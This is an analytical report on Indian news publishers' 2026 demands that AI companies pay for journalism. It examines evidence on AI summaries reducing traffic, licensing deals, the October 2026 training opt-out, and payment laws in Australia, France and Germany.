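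### "Digital colonialism" and an Indian AI system

Purie also complained that global technology companies treat Indian publishers differently from Western ones. exchange4media's *At AI Impact Summit, Kalli Purie shares 9-point charter to safeguard journalism* (2026) reports that she called this "digital colonialism", while other outlets report the phrase as "digital imperialism". She may have used both, since several of those outlets also quote her warning that "the cost of decolonising later will be far higher" if journalism is hollowed out now.

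Reporters understood the complaint in different ways. Exchange4media described it as a complaint about double standards between Indian and Western publishers. MediaNews4U's *AI cannot mine journalism for free* (2026) said it was about the unpaid scraping and summarising of Indian journalism. Sarun, in *AI can’t replace accountability, assert media titans*, connected it with reliance on foreign AI systems.

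Each version needs different evidence and a different remedy. To show double standards, Purie would have to compare Indian publishers with Western ones of similar size, and the reports contain no such comparison. The contracts that ANI cited to DPIIT's committee give her some support, but they show only that some Western publishers get paid. Publishers in many countries complain of unpaid scraping, and payment would resolve that complaint. It would not end reliance on foreign systems, because an American company that paid Indian publishers well would still decide how its chatbot presents Indian news.

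The best-known line of the speech criticised influencers as well as AI companies. Indian reporters take risks to find original stories, Purie said, and "influencers and AI summaries should not eat out on that labour for free." The moral claim is easy to understand, but the legal claim is weaker when an influencer or an AI summary takes only the facts.

Her answer to foreign dependence was a "sovereign India stack", meaning all the layers that an AI service needs, from chips and data centres to models and applications. She wanted it designed around the interests of citizens. According to Frontlist, other panellists gave a practical reason for building one, saying that foreign models do poorly in Indian languages and lack local knowledge. If they are right, publishers in Hindi, Malayalam and other Indian languages have something valuable to sell, because their archives contain the kind of text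 these models lack.

But an Indian AI company would not necessarily pay for that text. Most of the technology companies that DPIIT's committee consulted, which included Indian start-ups, wanted to train on copyrighted works without paying. Charging Indian developers for news would also make their systems more expensive to build. The government could subsidise or exempt them, but an exemption would leave publishers unpaid by the companies they want India to have. No account of the session shows Purie addressing this conflict.

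### Tanmay Maheshwari's plan

Tanmay Maheshwari, managing director of the Hindi newspaper group Amar Ujala, spoke after Purie. He called her agenda "great" and said the question now was how to carry it out. Kumar reported Maheshwari's four-part plan.

The first was a signature on original, verified content. Maheshwari wanted the government and large technology companies to label the source of such content, using existing methods such as blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter unnoticed. Kumar did not give the technical details, but digital signatures usually use a pair of keys. Amar Ujala would sign an article or video with a secret key, and anyone could use the matching public key to check that Amar Ujala had issued it and that nobody had changed it since.

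This would help a reader who receives a doctored clip with a newspaper's logo on it, because the clip would fail the check. It would not prove that the original report was true, and it would not help much with AI summaries, because a summary in new words contains no signed text. Maheshwari also wanted the government to help label news as "verified", which may worry publishers that criticise the government.

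The second part was traceability. Maheshwari argued that if everyone can see where a piece of content began, investigators can trace its misuse to whoever manipulated it, and that people who know this will be less willing to manipulate it. This seems too optimistic. A signature identifies the honest publisher of the original, but someone who alters a copy can leave it unsigned, and finding that person would still require records from the platforms where the copy appeared.

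Maheshwari's third proposal was that the government open its data to Indian organisations that train AI models. He said that many important datasets were not digitised or not available at scale, and gave healthcare, public transport, regulatory data and criminal records as examples. Bus timetables and regulatory filings should be fairly easy to release. Health and criminal records contain private information, so the government would need to anonymise them or restrict access. The published accounts do not describe how he would handle this.

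The last part was about public infrastructure. Maheshwari compared chips and computing capacity to roads, dams and airports, which governments often build before private companies come in, and he pointed to China's public investment. He said it made little sense even to talk of an Indian model without chips and data, and added a Hindi saying that cream forms only on milk, never on water.

He offered this as a way to carry out Purie's charter, but none of the four parts, as reported, makes an AI company pay a publisher. Signatures could still help a payment scheme. DPIIT's committee expected false claims and duplicate entries in its proposed register of works, and a dated signature would help show which publisher issued an article first. A court or collecting society would still have to decide who owns the article.

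Sarun also quotes Maheshwari as saying that "the accuracy level of AI right now is around 50 to 55 percent". Maheshwari gave no source and did not say which system or task he meant. Accuracy varies greatly between models and tasks, so no single figure could describe AI in general. The remark shows that he thinks editors must check AI output, but it is not evidence of how often AI systems get news wrong.

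### Who asked for payment

Purie's demand received most of the coverage, but she was not the only speaker to bring up payment. NDTV reported that the speakers as a group considered proper credit and fair payment important for journalism. Individual speakers gave payment very different weight.

| Speaker | Post | Payment, in the published accounts | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalli Purie | Vice-chairperson and executive editor-in-chief, India Today Group | Demanded it | The charter, accountability, Indian AI |
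| Robert Whitehead | INMA; reports differ on his post | Asked for it | Lost traffic and intellectual property |
| Mohit Jain | Chief operating officer and executive director, Bennett Coleman | Raised it as an open question | Trust and human oversight |
| Tanmay Maheshwari | Managing director, Amar Ujala | Praised Purie's charter, without a demand of his own | Signed content, data, infrastructure |
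| Navaneeth LV | Chief executive, The Hindu Group | No demand | Trust and newsroom uses of AI |
| Pawan Agarwal | Deputy managing director, Dainik Bhaskar Group | No demand | India's diversity |
| Sujata Gupta | Secretary general, DNPA | No demand on stage | Trust and journalism's public role |

Of the other speakers, Whitehead made the clearest case. NDTV calls him INMA's digital platform initiatives lead, while Sarun calls him its secretary general. He said that AI summaries were already reducing traffic to publishers' sites in several markets, and that if journalism makes AI systems more accurate, fair recognition and remuneration must follow. Unlike a copyright claim, his argument rests on how much journalism improves the product, so it could justify payment even for a summary that copies no sentences. The price would be hard to calculate, because someone would have to estimate how much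 worse the AI system would be without the news.

According to Sarun, Jain said that AI systems that collect, summarise and distribute journalism at scale take an active part in public discourse. NDTV attributes much the same point to Purie. Jain then asked whether publishers would receive fair value and attribution for the work that, in Sarun's paraphrase, "trains and feeds these models". Jain's question covers both training and retrieval, whereas DPIIT's proposed licence covers only training.

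Dhanam's *AI won't replace journalism* (2026) reports Jain's speech differently and does not mention payment. In that account, he argued that AI makes information cheap and trust scarce, so trust becomes more valuable. He called human oversight a structural necessity and noted that India caps foreign investment in news because news can influence elections, national security and markets. If readers do value trusted news more as AI output spreads, some publishers may earn more from subscriptions, but this will not help those whose readers never reach their sites.

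Navaneeth said that trust comes from institutions, not technology. He thought AI was most useful in newsrooms for drawing on a newspaper's archive to put current events in context. He said such tools should use the publisher's own verified material instead of the open web. The Hindu also uses AI to estimate how likely readers are to subscribe or leave, and tries to keep more of them. Navaneeth accepted that a publisher is responsible for incorrect content whether or not AI helped to produce it. Purie's call for penalties looks more consistent because at least one publisher on the panel accepted liability for its own AI errors.

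Agarwal warned against importing Western regulation or platform models, because India is very diverse and digital literacy varies widely. According to NDTV, the panel also discussed payment rules in France, Germany and Australia. India could adopt the principle of payment from these countries and still heed Agarwal's warning if it wrote its own rules. A small Hindi news site and a national English newspaper may need different rules, but Agarwal does not seem to have proposed any.

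Gupta opened the session by saying that AI was changing how people gather, distribute and trust news. She described journalism as democratic infrastructure, something a democracy needs in order to work. Her remarks on stage did not cover the DNPA's full position. The association had already said that training on members' work without consent infringes copyright, and had called for fair compensation. Before the DNPA's own conference later that month, she again said that publishers should help shape policy on compensation, as MediaNews4U (2026) reported.

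### Whether the publishers demanded rules

The accounts disagree most about what the publishers wanted to happen next. MediaNews4U wrote that the charter "seeks enforceable norms" and that the session showed a growing consensus for them. Shrama also used the phrase "enforceable norms", but neither quotes a speaker saying this. BestMediaInfo described Purie's speech as a request to governments and technology platforms to fix the rules between AI and news.

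Other outlets described something milder. NDTV summarised the speakers as saying that publishers and technology companies should "talk to each other regularly". afaqs! reported a discussion of "structured dialogue", and *Kalli Purie unveils 9-point AI charter for news media at summit*, on the trade site Indian Television, reports that the panellists agreed on structured talks. An AI company could hold such talks without paying anyone.

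The difference has more to do with which part of the session each outlet covered than with who owns the outlet. NDTV and Business Today both belong to DNPA members, yet NDTV reported talks and Business Today reported a need for enforceable norms. The accounts that mention enforceable norms concentrate on Purie, while NDTV summarised the whole panel and did not mention her charter.

Purie in effect demanded rules, because her call for severe penalties makes little sense without a law. There is less evidence that the other groups did. Shrama, writing for an outlet in Purie's group, reported that executives from The Hindu, the Times of India, Amar Ujala and Dainik Bhaskar agreed to give the framework "a formal shape". MediaNews4U reported broad agreement on formalising principles, but afaqs! said only that these groups took part. Apart from Maheshwari's praise, no account quotes another executive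 endorsing the charter. The other groups may well have agreed with its general aims without agreeing on a law.

An account from outside the Indian press supports the claim about payment more firmly than the claim about rules. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by an attendee from the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), describes a discussion between leaders of major Indian news organisations that was almost certainly this session. It reports panellists arguing that AI systems that distribute and summarise news should meet higher standards of accountability and fair compensation. It does not mention a charter or a demand for legislation.

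As far as the reports show, nobody at the session proposed a payment rate, a way to calculate one, or a draft law. Purie's reference to the Magnificent Seven was the closest anyone came to naming who should pay. The publishers also took no common position on the mandatory blanket licence, although they had sent DPIIT their objections to it weeks earlier.

A panel discussion is a poor place for executives of competing companies to settle a rate. Silence on the government's licensing scheme may also have been useful to them. Attacking it at a government summit would have meant opposing the only official plan that promised them money, and endorsing it would have meant giving up their right to refuse. The phrase "fair value" let them ask for payment while leaving both options open, though this explanation of their motives is only a guess.

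Later in February, the DNPA's chairperson, Mariam Mammen Mathew of Manorama Online, listed points its leaders had made at the summit, including "licensing frameworks" and "revenue-sharing conversations" (BestMediaInfo, 2026). These terms are somewhat more specific than fair value, but they still fit both DPIIT's royalty, which is a share of revenue under a licence, and some private contracts that a publisher is free to refuse. Mathew also said that collective representation becomes essential as digital markets concentrate. This might mean publishers bargaining as a group, an option the working paper had considered and rejected.

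Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister in charge of MeitY, responded to the demand the next day, saying that AI platforms should pay news publishers. BestMediaInfo noted that he outlined no specific regulatory framework.

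## What AI answers cost publishers, and what AI companies pay them

AI summaries take readers away from websites. In the best experiment so far, they cut clicks on ordinary search results by almost 40% on the searches where they appeared. That effect is probably too small to explain why some of India's largest news sites lost half their visits in a year. The publishers are mostly right that AI companies pay Western publishers but not Indian ones, although Google had included the Times of India in a paid pilot two months before the New Delhi session.

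### What happens when an AI summary appears

Comparing searches that produce an AI summary with those that don't can mislead, because the searches themselves differ. Someone who wants a cricket score, for example, may click on nothing whether or not a summary appears. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) avoided this problem with a randomized experiment. In early 2026, 1,065 Americans who used Chrome on desktop computers were recruited to install a browser extension for two weeks. For one randomly chosen group, the extension removed Google's AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the space. Another group saw Google as usual.

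In the study, Google produced an AI Overview for about 42% of searches. On those searches, people who saw the AI Overview clicked on 0.38 ordinary results per search, 38% fewer than the 0.61 for people for whom it was hidden. Their searches were also 33% more likely to end without any click. When Google produced no AI Overview, the two groups clicked about equally often, which is good evidence that the AI Overviews caused the difference. PPC Land reported that a revised version of the study put the fall in clicks at 39.8%.

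People who saw AI Overviews searched no more often than people who did not, and clicked on advertisements just as much. Google's advertising income therefore probably did not fall, while other websites lost visits. Both groups were equally satisfied with their searches, which weakens the argument that publishers are losing visits to a better service.

The top three results lost the most clicks, so publishers that rank well have the most to lose. But the study covered all kinds of websites, and only desktop users in the United States. Most Indians go online by phone, where a summary takes up more of the screen, so the effect in India may be larger, though nobody seems to have measured it.

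An earlier observational study by the Pew Research Center found a similar pattern. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) followed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. Users clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and in 15% of visits to pages without one. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the length and wording of the searches. Users clicked on a source cited in the AI Overview about 1% of the time. The researchers reran the searches in April to see which ones produced an AI Overview, so they may have misclassified some searches.

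*Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (Liu, 2026) cites a second randomised experiment that also found a fall of about 40%. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared English Wikipedia articles with the same articles in other languages and found that AI Overviews reduced visits to Wikipedia too. On Reddit, however, activity rose in discussion groups that AI Overviews could cite, perhaps because readers wanted to see or join the conversation. A news report usually offers less reason to click once the reader knows the facts.

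Google disputes the publishers' account. In August 2025 Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, wrote on the company's blog that ordinary results were sending websites about as many clicks in total as a year earlier. She said slightly more of these were "quality clicks", where the user does not quickly return to the results. Reid published no figures, but said some sites were losing traffic while others, such as forums and video sites, were gaining it.

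Her claim can be true even if the experiments are right. Total clicks can stay level if people search more each year, and a two-week experiment would miss such slow growth. But a stable total doesn't help a newspaper much if the clicks are going to forums.

Chatbots send readers to websites even less often. In research that Liu cites, 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to another site, compared with 31.1% of Google searches. Publishers may therefore lose more visits when a reader switches from Google to ChatGPT than when a reader stays with Google and sees AI Overviews.

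### Why Indian news sites lost so many visits

In October 2026, Indian sites had four of the six steepest falls in visits among the world's 50 largest English-language news sites. *NYT traffic gains 11%* (Rijo, 2026) reports that visits to News18 fell 58% from a year earlier and visits to the Hindustan Times fell 50%. *AI firms offer a 'do not train' switch* (Reddy, 2026), published in the Indian newspaper The Pioneer, reports that visits to the other two, the Indian Express and India Today, each fell 40% or more. Three of the four sites belong to founders of the DNPA, and one of them to Kalli Purie's group.

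Each month, the British trade magazine Press Gazette publishes estimates by the web analytics firm Similarweb of visits to news sites from all sources, not just search. Its *Top 50 English-language news sites in the world* (2026) reports that the Hindustan Times had 84.4 million visits in August, 56% fewer than a year earlier, which implies a loss of more than 100 million monthly visits.

Sites elsewhere also lost readers, but usually fewer. Only ten of the 50 sites grew in October, the largest being the New York Times, which rose 11%. CNN was down 25% in August. Google introduced AI Overviews in the United States a few months before it brought them to India in August 2024, so they cannot easily explain why Indian sites did so much worse. They were also already in India when these comparisons began, so only their spread since then could have added to the fall. That spread was considerable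 in the United States, where the share of searches with an AI Overview rose from 15% to 43% in a year.

AI Overviews might account for a loss of roughly 16% of a site's search traffic. This estimate assumes that, as in the American experiment, they appear on 42% of searches and remove 38% of the clicks there. It also assumes that searches with and without them would otherwise bring equally many clicks. The effect on a site's total visits depends on the share that comes from search, which was 25% to 77% for the DNPA members in the Competition Commission's data.

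| Searches with an AI Overview | Share of the site's visits that come from search | Estimated loss of all visits |
|---|---|---|
| 42% | 25% | 4% |
| 42% | 50% | 8% |
| 42% | 77% | 12% |
| 100% | 77% | 29% |

Even the last row, which assumes an AI Overview on every search, shows a loss well below 50%. A site could lose more if its pages usually rank at the top or its readers have moved to AI Mode or chatbots. Still, AI Overviews alone probably did not halve the Hindustan Times' traffic.

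Reddy also cites changes to how Google orders ordinary search results as a cause, which could hurt one publisher badly and help its rival. Oneindia, another Indian site in the ranking, had 47% more visits in August than a year earlier, so whatever hurt the others did not affect all Indian publishers.

Google search sent news sites worldwide a third fewer visits in November 2025 than a year earlier, according to data from the analytics firm Chartbeat in *Journalism, Media, and Technology Trends and Predictions 2026*, a report by the Reuters Institute, a research centre at Oxford University. The data do not isolate the effect of AI. The media executives surveyed for the report expected search traffic to drop by another 43% within three years.

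Individual publishers have reported far larger losses. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) mentions the music site Stereogum, which blamed AI Overviews for a 70% drop in its advertising revenue, and The Planet D, a travel blog that closed after its traffic fell 90%. Such cases show how much a small site can lose, but they are a poor guide to the average loss, because sites that lost nothing have no reason to speak up.

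Readers in India are also moving to video and social media. In the Reuters Institute's Digital News Report 2026, Indian respondents used YouTube more than any other social platform for news, closely followed by WhatsApp. Social media use for news rose sharply in the past year, after staying close to television use for five years. *Alarm bells are ringing in my brain*, the Reuters Institute's account of the report's Indian launch, states that 22% of the survey's Indian respondents used chatbots for news, compared with 10% globally.

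The survey covered mainly English-speaking internet users, so its numbers do not describe India as a whole. It also recorded what people use but not what they have stopped using, so someone who asks a chatbot about an election may still read the Indian Express.

Dhanya Rajendran, editor-in-chief of the news site The News Minute, said at the launch that her site had become harder to find through search and had turned to video. It has 750,000 YouTube subscribers but now competes with influencers there. Rajendran also blamed news organisations for some of the loss, because many post whole articles as slides on Instagram or X, which leaves readers no reason to visit their sites. Payment from AI companies would not solve this problem. No study appears to have measured how much of the Indian decline comes from video and social media rather than AI.

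There is equally little evidence on whether Indian-language sites lose fewer readers than English ones. Press Gazette's ranking covers English-language sites. Oneindia, which is growing, also publishes in several Indian languages, but one site proves little. Mariam Mammen Mathew of the Malayalam site Manorama Online, now the DNPA's chairperson, told an industry forum by mid-2025 that an English-language publisher she knew expected to lose 30% of its traffic in two years. She thought publishers like hers had "a little more time", Henriksson reported in *AI's impact on journalism*.

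That guess was reasonable if AI systems write worse Malayalam than English, but Malayalam publishers' advantage shrinks as the systems improve. Hindi publishers probably had less of an advantage to begin with, because Google offered AI Overviews in Hindi as soon as it launched them in India.

### What the licensing deals buy

AI companies have paid news publishers for archives to train models on, current articles for retrieval, and the right to show users summaries and quotations. Many contracts cover more than one of these. The companies have not published most of their terms, and the best-known prices come from press reports.

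| Deal | Reported price | What it buys |
|---|---|---|
| Associated Press and OpenAI, July 2023 | Not disclosed | Part of the agency's text archive, for training |
| Axel Springer (German owner of Bild and Politico) and OpenAI, December 2023 | Tens of millions of euros | Training, and summaries of current articles with links |
| Le Monde and OpenAI, March 2024 | Not disclosed | Training, and use of articles in ChatGPT's answers |
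| Financial Times and OpenAI, April 2024 | Not disclosed | Training, and summaries and quotations with links |
| News Corp and OpenAI, May 2024 | More than $250 million over five years | Current and archived articles, for answers and to improve OpenAI's products |
| New York Times and Amazon, May 2025 | $20 million to $25 million a year | Training, and summaries and short excerpts in products such as Alexa |

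The Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns, reported the prices of the last two deals. The $250 million includes credits for using OpenAI's technology, so News Corp receives less than that in cash.

A publisher can't easily sell its archive to the same AI company twice, because the company already has the old articles. An AI company that wants fresh news needs continuing live access, which the publisher can sell every year.

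These sums are small relative to the revenue of the publishers that receive them. The New York Times Company had revenue of about $2.6 billion in 2024, so Amazon's payment adds less than 1%. A newspaper that depends on online advertising would lose far more money if its visits fell by half than it would gain from a payment on that scale.

AI companies also pay according to use. Liu notes that by September 2026 Google was reportedly paying about a hundred invited publishers when their content contributed to an AI answer, though their names are not public. Digiday, a media and advertising trade publication, describes marketplaces such as Microsoft's, where publishers can offer content to AI developers without negotiating a separate contract with each one. It still considers publishers far from having the advantage.

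### Which Indian publishers get paid

The clearest Indian exception is the Times of India, which Google named in December 2025 as a partner in a commercial pilot, along with the Guardian, the Washington Post, Der Spiegel and others. Google pays the partners an undisclosed amount and tests AI features, including article summaries, on their Google News pages. The payment is mainly for display, and Google did not describe it as a licence to train on the newspaper's archive. The paper's publisher, Bennett Coleman, was on the New Delhi panel two months after the announcement.

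Google had paid Indian publishers before, but not for AI. In 2021 it launched News Showcase in India, which pays publishers to display chosen articles, with about 30 partners including The Hindu and the Indian Express. FT Strategies' *robots.txt as strategic intent*, an analysis by the Financial Times' consulting business, counts such licences separately from AI deals. It lists 48 commercial relationships between publishers and technology companies, including 30 for AI or AI search and 14 for News Showcase.

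No Indian publisher appears to have announced a training licence with a reported price. Private contracts may exist, and some of the hundred publishers Google invited could be Indian. The Hindu Group still seemed to be looking for a deal in 2026. Its chief digital business officer, Pradeep Gairola, said at the Digital News Report launch that he supported blocking AI crawlers and wanted to get developers to negotiate. He expected AI to become The Hindu's second-biggest consumer, after subscribers.

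The announced deals therefore support Purie's complaint of unequal treatment, but the divide is only partly between India and the West. AI companies have signed with a few prominent publishers, and most local newspapers in Europe and America probably receive nothing either. Size doesn't fully explain who gets a deal, because India's largest groups have bigger audiences than many of the Western publishers that have one.

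### Why one archive is worth more than another

An AI company will pay for an archive if going without it would lose the company more than the archive costs. The archive of a Marathi daily that covers one district might contain the only record of hundreds of local council meetings, but it adds little to a general model already trained on a vast amount of other text. Few users will ask about those meetings, and negotiating a contract and cleaning up scanned pages could easily cost the company more than it would earn from the answers.

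A large English-language archive is easier to use and to sell. It may hold decades of edited, dated and digitised articles whose ownership is clear, and its subjects interest users in many countries who pay for AI subscriptions. Indian users bring in less money, and from November 2025 OpenAI gave them a year of one of its paid ChatGPT plans for free. An AI company might also pay for a well-known name because it reassures users, which a regional daily's name cannot do outside its area.

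The threat of a lawsuit also raises the price of a licence. The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023, and American courts can award up to $150,000 for each registered work that a company wilfully infringed, without proof of actual loss. India's Copyright Act does not provide for such damages. A licence with a large American publisher can therefore save an AI company far more than the articles are worth, while a regional Indian daily can threaten it with much smaller losses.

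A publisher does not need to work in English to get a deal with an AI company, since Le Monde and Axel Springer have deals. Good text is scarcer in Indian languages than in English, which should help Hindi or Malayalam publishers once AI companies compete seriously for users in those languages. A group of regional papers selling their archives together might then get a price that none could get alone.

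A publisher can charge AI companies only for content it can withhold. A threat to leave Google's AI Overviews was hardly credible while leaving also meant losing ordinary search traffic. In June, Google began testing a setting that lets sites leave without that loss, and it opened the setting to all websites worldwide on 31 August. Liu looked for sites that used it and found almost none. After a week, more than 99.5% of 14,871 sites that already blocked AI crawlers were still being cited in AI Overviews, and after eleven weeks the share that went uncited had not risen.

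Liu studied American search results and had to infer who had opted out, because only a site's owner can see the setting. The finding is still bad news for publishers that hoped the setting would make Google negotiate. A site that opts out loses its remaining clicks from the AI Overview, and Google can usually cite another source. In June, Southern (2026) pointed out in *Google Gives Sites AI Search Opt-Out* that Google did not yet give sites the click data they needed to decide whether to opt out.

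When ten Indian sites cover a national story in similar words, each has very little bargaining power. An exclusive investigation gives its publisher more, but only until rivals report the same facts. Publishers would have more if they agreed to leave together, and Liu suggests they might then negotiate payment without having to leave. India's competition law could make such an agreement risky.

### The training opt-out of October 2026

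On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic backed a single way for websites to refuse AI training. Until then, a publisher had to name each company's crawler or control in its robots.txt file and keep the list up to date. With the new signal, NDTV could refuse training on its whole site by adding two lines to that file:

```
User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
```

The first line names a use, where robots.txt normally names a crawler. The second applies the refusal to every page. A publisher could add another line to permit training on some pages, such as its press releases. Sasson (2026) warns in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* that existing rules, even a general rule addressed to all crawlers, do not count as the new signal. A publisher that wants to use the signal has to add the lines.

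When the four companies made their announcements, none had said it was reading the signal. *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Microsoft will start on 1 February 2027 and Google in early 2027. Anthropic, whose engineer Kevin Kelley wrote the specification, had begun work on it but gave no date. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* promises to implement it "in the coming months" and calls the effort voluntary.

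The announcement does not commit other AI developers. Alissa Cooper, who heads the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, writes in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (2026) that the specification has no official status as an internet standard. Anyone may submit a draft of this kind to the standards body, which receives over 1,000 a year. But Cooper thinks adoption by the four largest search and AI companies could make it the usual method anyway.

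The signal applies when a company reads it, so it cannot remove what a model has already learned. If OpenAI trained a model on an NDTV article in 2024 and NDTV added the two lines in 2027, the model would stay the same. The companies did not offer to retrain existing models or pay for past use. NDTV's opt-out would also not cover copies of the article on other sites, a weakness of opt-outs that the DPIIT committee had pointed out.

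The signal also does not bring back lost readers. Google will treat it like its existing Google-Extended control, which does not affect AI Overviews, and publishers that refuse AI training still face changes to search rankings and competition from video. Cooper finds it notable that the specification has no matching preference for search, even though the companies that run almost all web search have backed it.

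Large publishers already treat AI training and AI search differently. Of the 70 that FT Strategies examined, 39 fully blocked OpenAI's training crawler, but only 16 blocked its search crawler. They have good reason to do so, since research cited by Liu found that news sites fell in traffic rankings when they blocked the search crawler, but not when they blocked the training crawler.

The new signal could still help Indian publishers sell training rights, since a developer that honours it would need separate permission to use their future articles. The DPIIT committee's compulsory licence would give developers that permission automatically, and publishers would receive only the royalty.

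## The foreign payment laws the speakers cited

None of the foreign measures discussed in New Delhi makes an AI company pay to train on news or to summarise it. Norway pays newspapers to use their content in AI training, but with public money and for a public model. The other payments come from search and social media companies, mainly Google, and either predate most AI summaries or do not cover them.

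According to NDTV, the panel discussed Australia's bargaining code, payment rules in France and Germany, and the EU's AI Act. NDTV also reported that South Africa and Norway were "working on steps" to support journalism, but both countries had taken their main decisions before the summit opened.

### Australia's bargaining code

Australia's Parliament passed the News Media Bargaining Code in February 2021. A bargaining code requires large platforms to negotiate payment with news publishers, usually with arbitration if the talks fail. Australia's code applies only to companies and services that the Treasurer, the country's finance minister, has designated. Before designating a company, the Treasurer must consider whether it has much more bargaining power than Australian news businesses and whether its existing deals contribute significantly to Australian news.

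A designated company must bargain in good faith with any registered news business that asks. To register, a publisher needs annual revenue above A$150,000, which excludes the smallest. Publishers may bargain as a group. If negotiation and mediation fail to settle the price, it is set by final-offer arbitration, in which each side names one sum covering two years and a panel must choose between them. The panel considers what each side gains from having the news on the platform, what the news costs to produce, and whether the price would be an undue burden on the platform. It may adjust an offer only if both offers would seriously harm the public interest.

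An invented example shows why this encourages moderate bids. A publisher and a platform both expect the panel's estimate of a fair price to fall between A$10 million and A$20 million, with every figure in that range equally likely. The panel will choose the offer closer to its estimate. The platform offers A$10 million, and the publisher has to decide how much to ask for.

| Publisher's bid | Chance that the panel picks it | Average result for the publisher |
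|---|---|---|
| A$30 million | 0% | A$10 million |
| A$25 million | 25% | A$13.75 million |
| A$20 million | 50% | A$15 million |
| A$16 million | 70% | A$14.2 million |

If the publisher asks for A$25 million and the platform offers A$10 million, the publisher wins only if the panel's figure is above the midpoint of A$17.5 million. Asking for A$20 million instead means receiving less if it wins, but doubles its chance of winning. Similarly, a platform that offers nothing against a A$20 million bid is certain to lose and pay the full amount, whereas offering A$10 million lowers its average payment to A$15 million. In ordinary arbitration, the panel could split the difference, which rewards both sides for exaggerating.

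The method works less well when neither side can predict the panel's figure. If that figure could be anywhere from zero to A$100 million, the two sides' best bids in this example are zero and A$100 million. This would be a serious problem in disputes over AI, because publishers and developers don't agree even roughly on what an article is worth when an AI uses it in an answer.

Nobody has yet tested the arbitration rules, because no Treasurer has designated a company. At first, the threat of designation was enough to get Google and Facebook (now Meta) to pay publishers. Google had said it might withdraw its search engine from Australia, and Facebook blocked news there for about a week in February 2021. After the government amended the bill to give companies more credit for voluntary deals, the two companies signed more than 30. The terms are secret, but Rod Sims, who then headed the competition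 regulator, put the deals' value at over A$200 million a year. The companies also chose whom to pay, and Meta refused a deal with SBS, a public broadcaster.

In March 2024 Meta announced that it would not renew its Australian deals, reportedly worth about A$70 million a year. The government could have designated Meta, but the company had already stopped carrying news in Canada to avoid a similar law and could have done the same in Australia. State of Digital Publishing calls this the loophole that Australia's newer laws are meant to close.

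### The charge that replaced the threat

Reuters' *Australia passes law to levy tech giants that fail to pay* (2026) reported that Parliament passed those laws on 20 August 2026. They create the News Bargaining Incentive, a charge on large platforms that do not make enough deals with publishers. The Australian Taxation Office's page *News bargaining incentive* states that the charge took effect on 27 August and applies from the 2025–26 financial year. The charge covers groups that run a significant search or social media service and earn more than A$250 million a year from digital advertising in Australia.

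The charge is 2.5% of that advertising revenue. A platform can reduce it by paying publishers, but only if it has agreements with at least eight news businesses, according to ChannelNews' *Australia passes new law to make tech giants pay for news*. Platforms can no longer avoid the charge by dropping news, because it applies whether or not they carry any (Stan, 2026, *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law*).

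The government designed the charge so that deals with publishers would cost platforms less than paying it. On 3 August it announced that deals worth 1.5% of revenue would cancel the whole charge, and that spending on small outlets would count double against it, AdNews reported in *News Bargaining Incentive tweaks spark backlash* (2026). A platform with A$1 billion in Australian advertising revenue could pay the A$25 million charge or spend A$15 million on deals, or only A$12.5 million if all the deals were with small outlets. Unlike the charge, payments to publishers are tax-deductible, so at Australia's 30% company tax rate the A$15 million would cost A$10.5 million after tax.

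Money from the charge goes into a fund for journalism. According to an analysis by the University of Technology Sydney's Centre for Media Transition (UTS, 2026), the government will give 5% of the fund to Australian Associated Press, the national news agency, and 5% to grants for organisations with revenue under A$150,000. It will divide the remaining 90% among publishers by their number of full-time editorial workers, including eligible freelancers but not presenters or opinion writers. Each worker counts as 1.2 if their employer is small, is regional or serves a diverse community.

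If the fund holds A$100 million and the publishers that apply have a total of 6,000 workers after weighting, each weighted worker brings in A$15,000. A regional site with 20 journalists would receive A$360,000, and a national group with 1,000 would receive A$15 million. Traffic and the number of articles do not affect the payment. Publishers must also maintain their staff numbers for the following year, which ties the payment to reporting more closely than a royalty on each article would.

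If platforms sign enough deals, the fund stays nearly empty and they still choose which publishers get paid. UTS expects larger media companies to benefit either way, partly because a publisher with private deals can also claim from the fund. The fund appears to have paid nothing yet.

The law does not cover AI platforms, according to AdNews' *Last minute News Bargaining Incentive tweaks 'a meaningful improvement'* (2026). The Next Web's *Australia unveils a 2.25% levy on Meta, Google, and TikTok’s local revenues* (2026) noted that the April draft had already excluded pure chatbot services. The charge probably applies to Google's advertising income from pages with AI summaries, but the company owes the same amount whether or not it summarises news. If Australians move from Google to chatbots, the revenue subject to the charge will shrink.

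The charge also creates diplomatic problems. *The News Bargaining Incentive is put on ice* (Gray, 2026) reported that the White House called the draft "foreign extortion". The White House would probably respond the same way to an Indian version.

### The press publishers' right in France and Germany

The European Union instead gave publishers a right they could license. Under Article 15 of its 2019 copyright directive, online services need a press publisher's permission to reproduce its publications. The right lasts for two years after publication and does not cover links, single words or "very short extracts". Publishers must give journalists a share of the income.

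France adopted the right first, in July 2019. Google responded by telling French publishers that it would show extracts from their articles only if they allowed it for free. Most agreed because they could not do without the traffic. The right therefore produced no money before April 2020, when the French competition regulator, the Autorité de la concurrence, ordered Google to negotiate. The regulator treated Google's conduct as a possible abuse of dominance.

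This took years, according to *Related rights*, the Autorité de la concurrence's announcement of a later fine. The regulator fined Google €500 million in July 2021 for disobeying the order. In June 2022 it accepted binding promises from the company to negotiate fairly and share the data publishers needed to work out a price. In March 2024 it fined Google another €250 million for breaking four of its seven promises and not cooperating with the trustee who monitored them. The fines go to the French state, but the pressure also brought publishers money. Google said in 2024 that it had agreements with about 280 French press publishers.

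The second fine was partly about AI. Google had trained the model behind its chatbot Bard, which it later renamed Gemini, on publishers' articles without telling them or the regulator. It also gave publishers no way to keep their articles out of Bard without affecting how those articles appeared in other Google services. The regulator found that this made it harder for publishers to negotiate payment. Indian publishers have made much the same complaint about AI Overviews and search.

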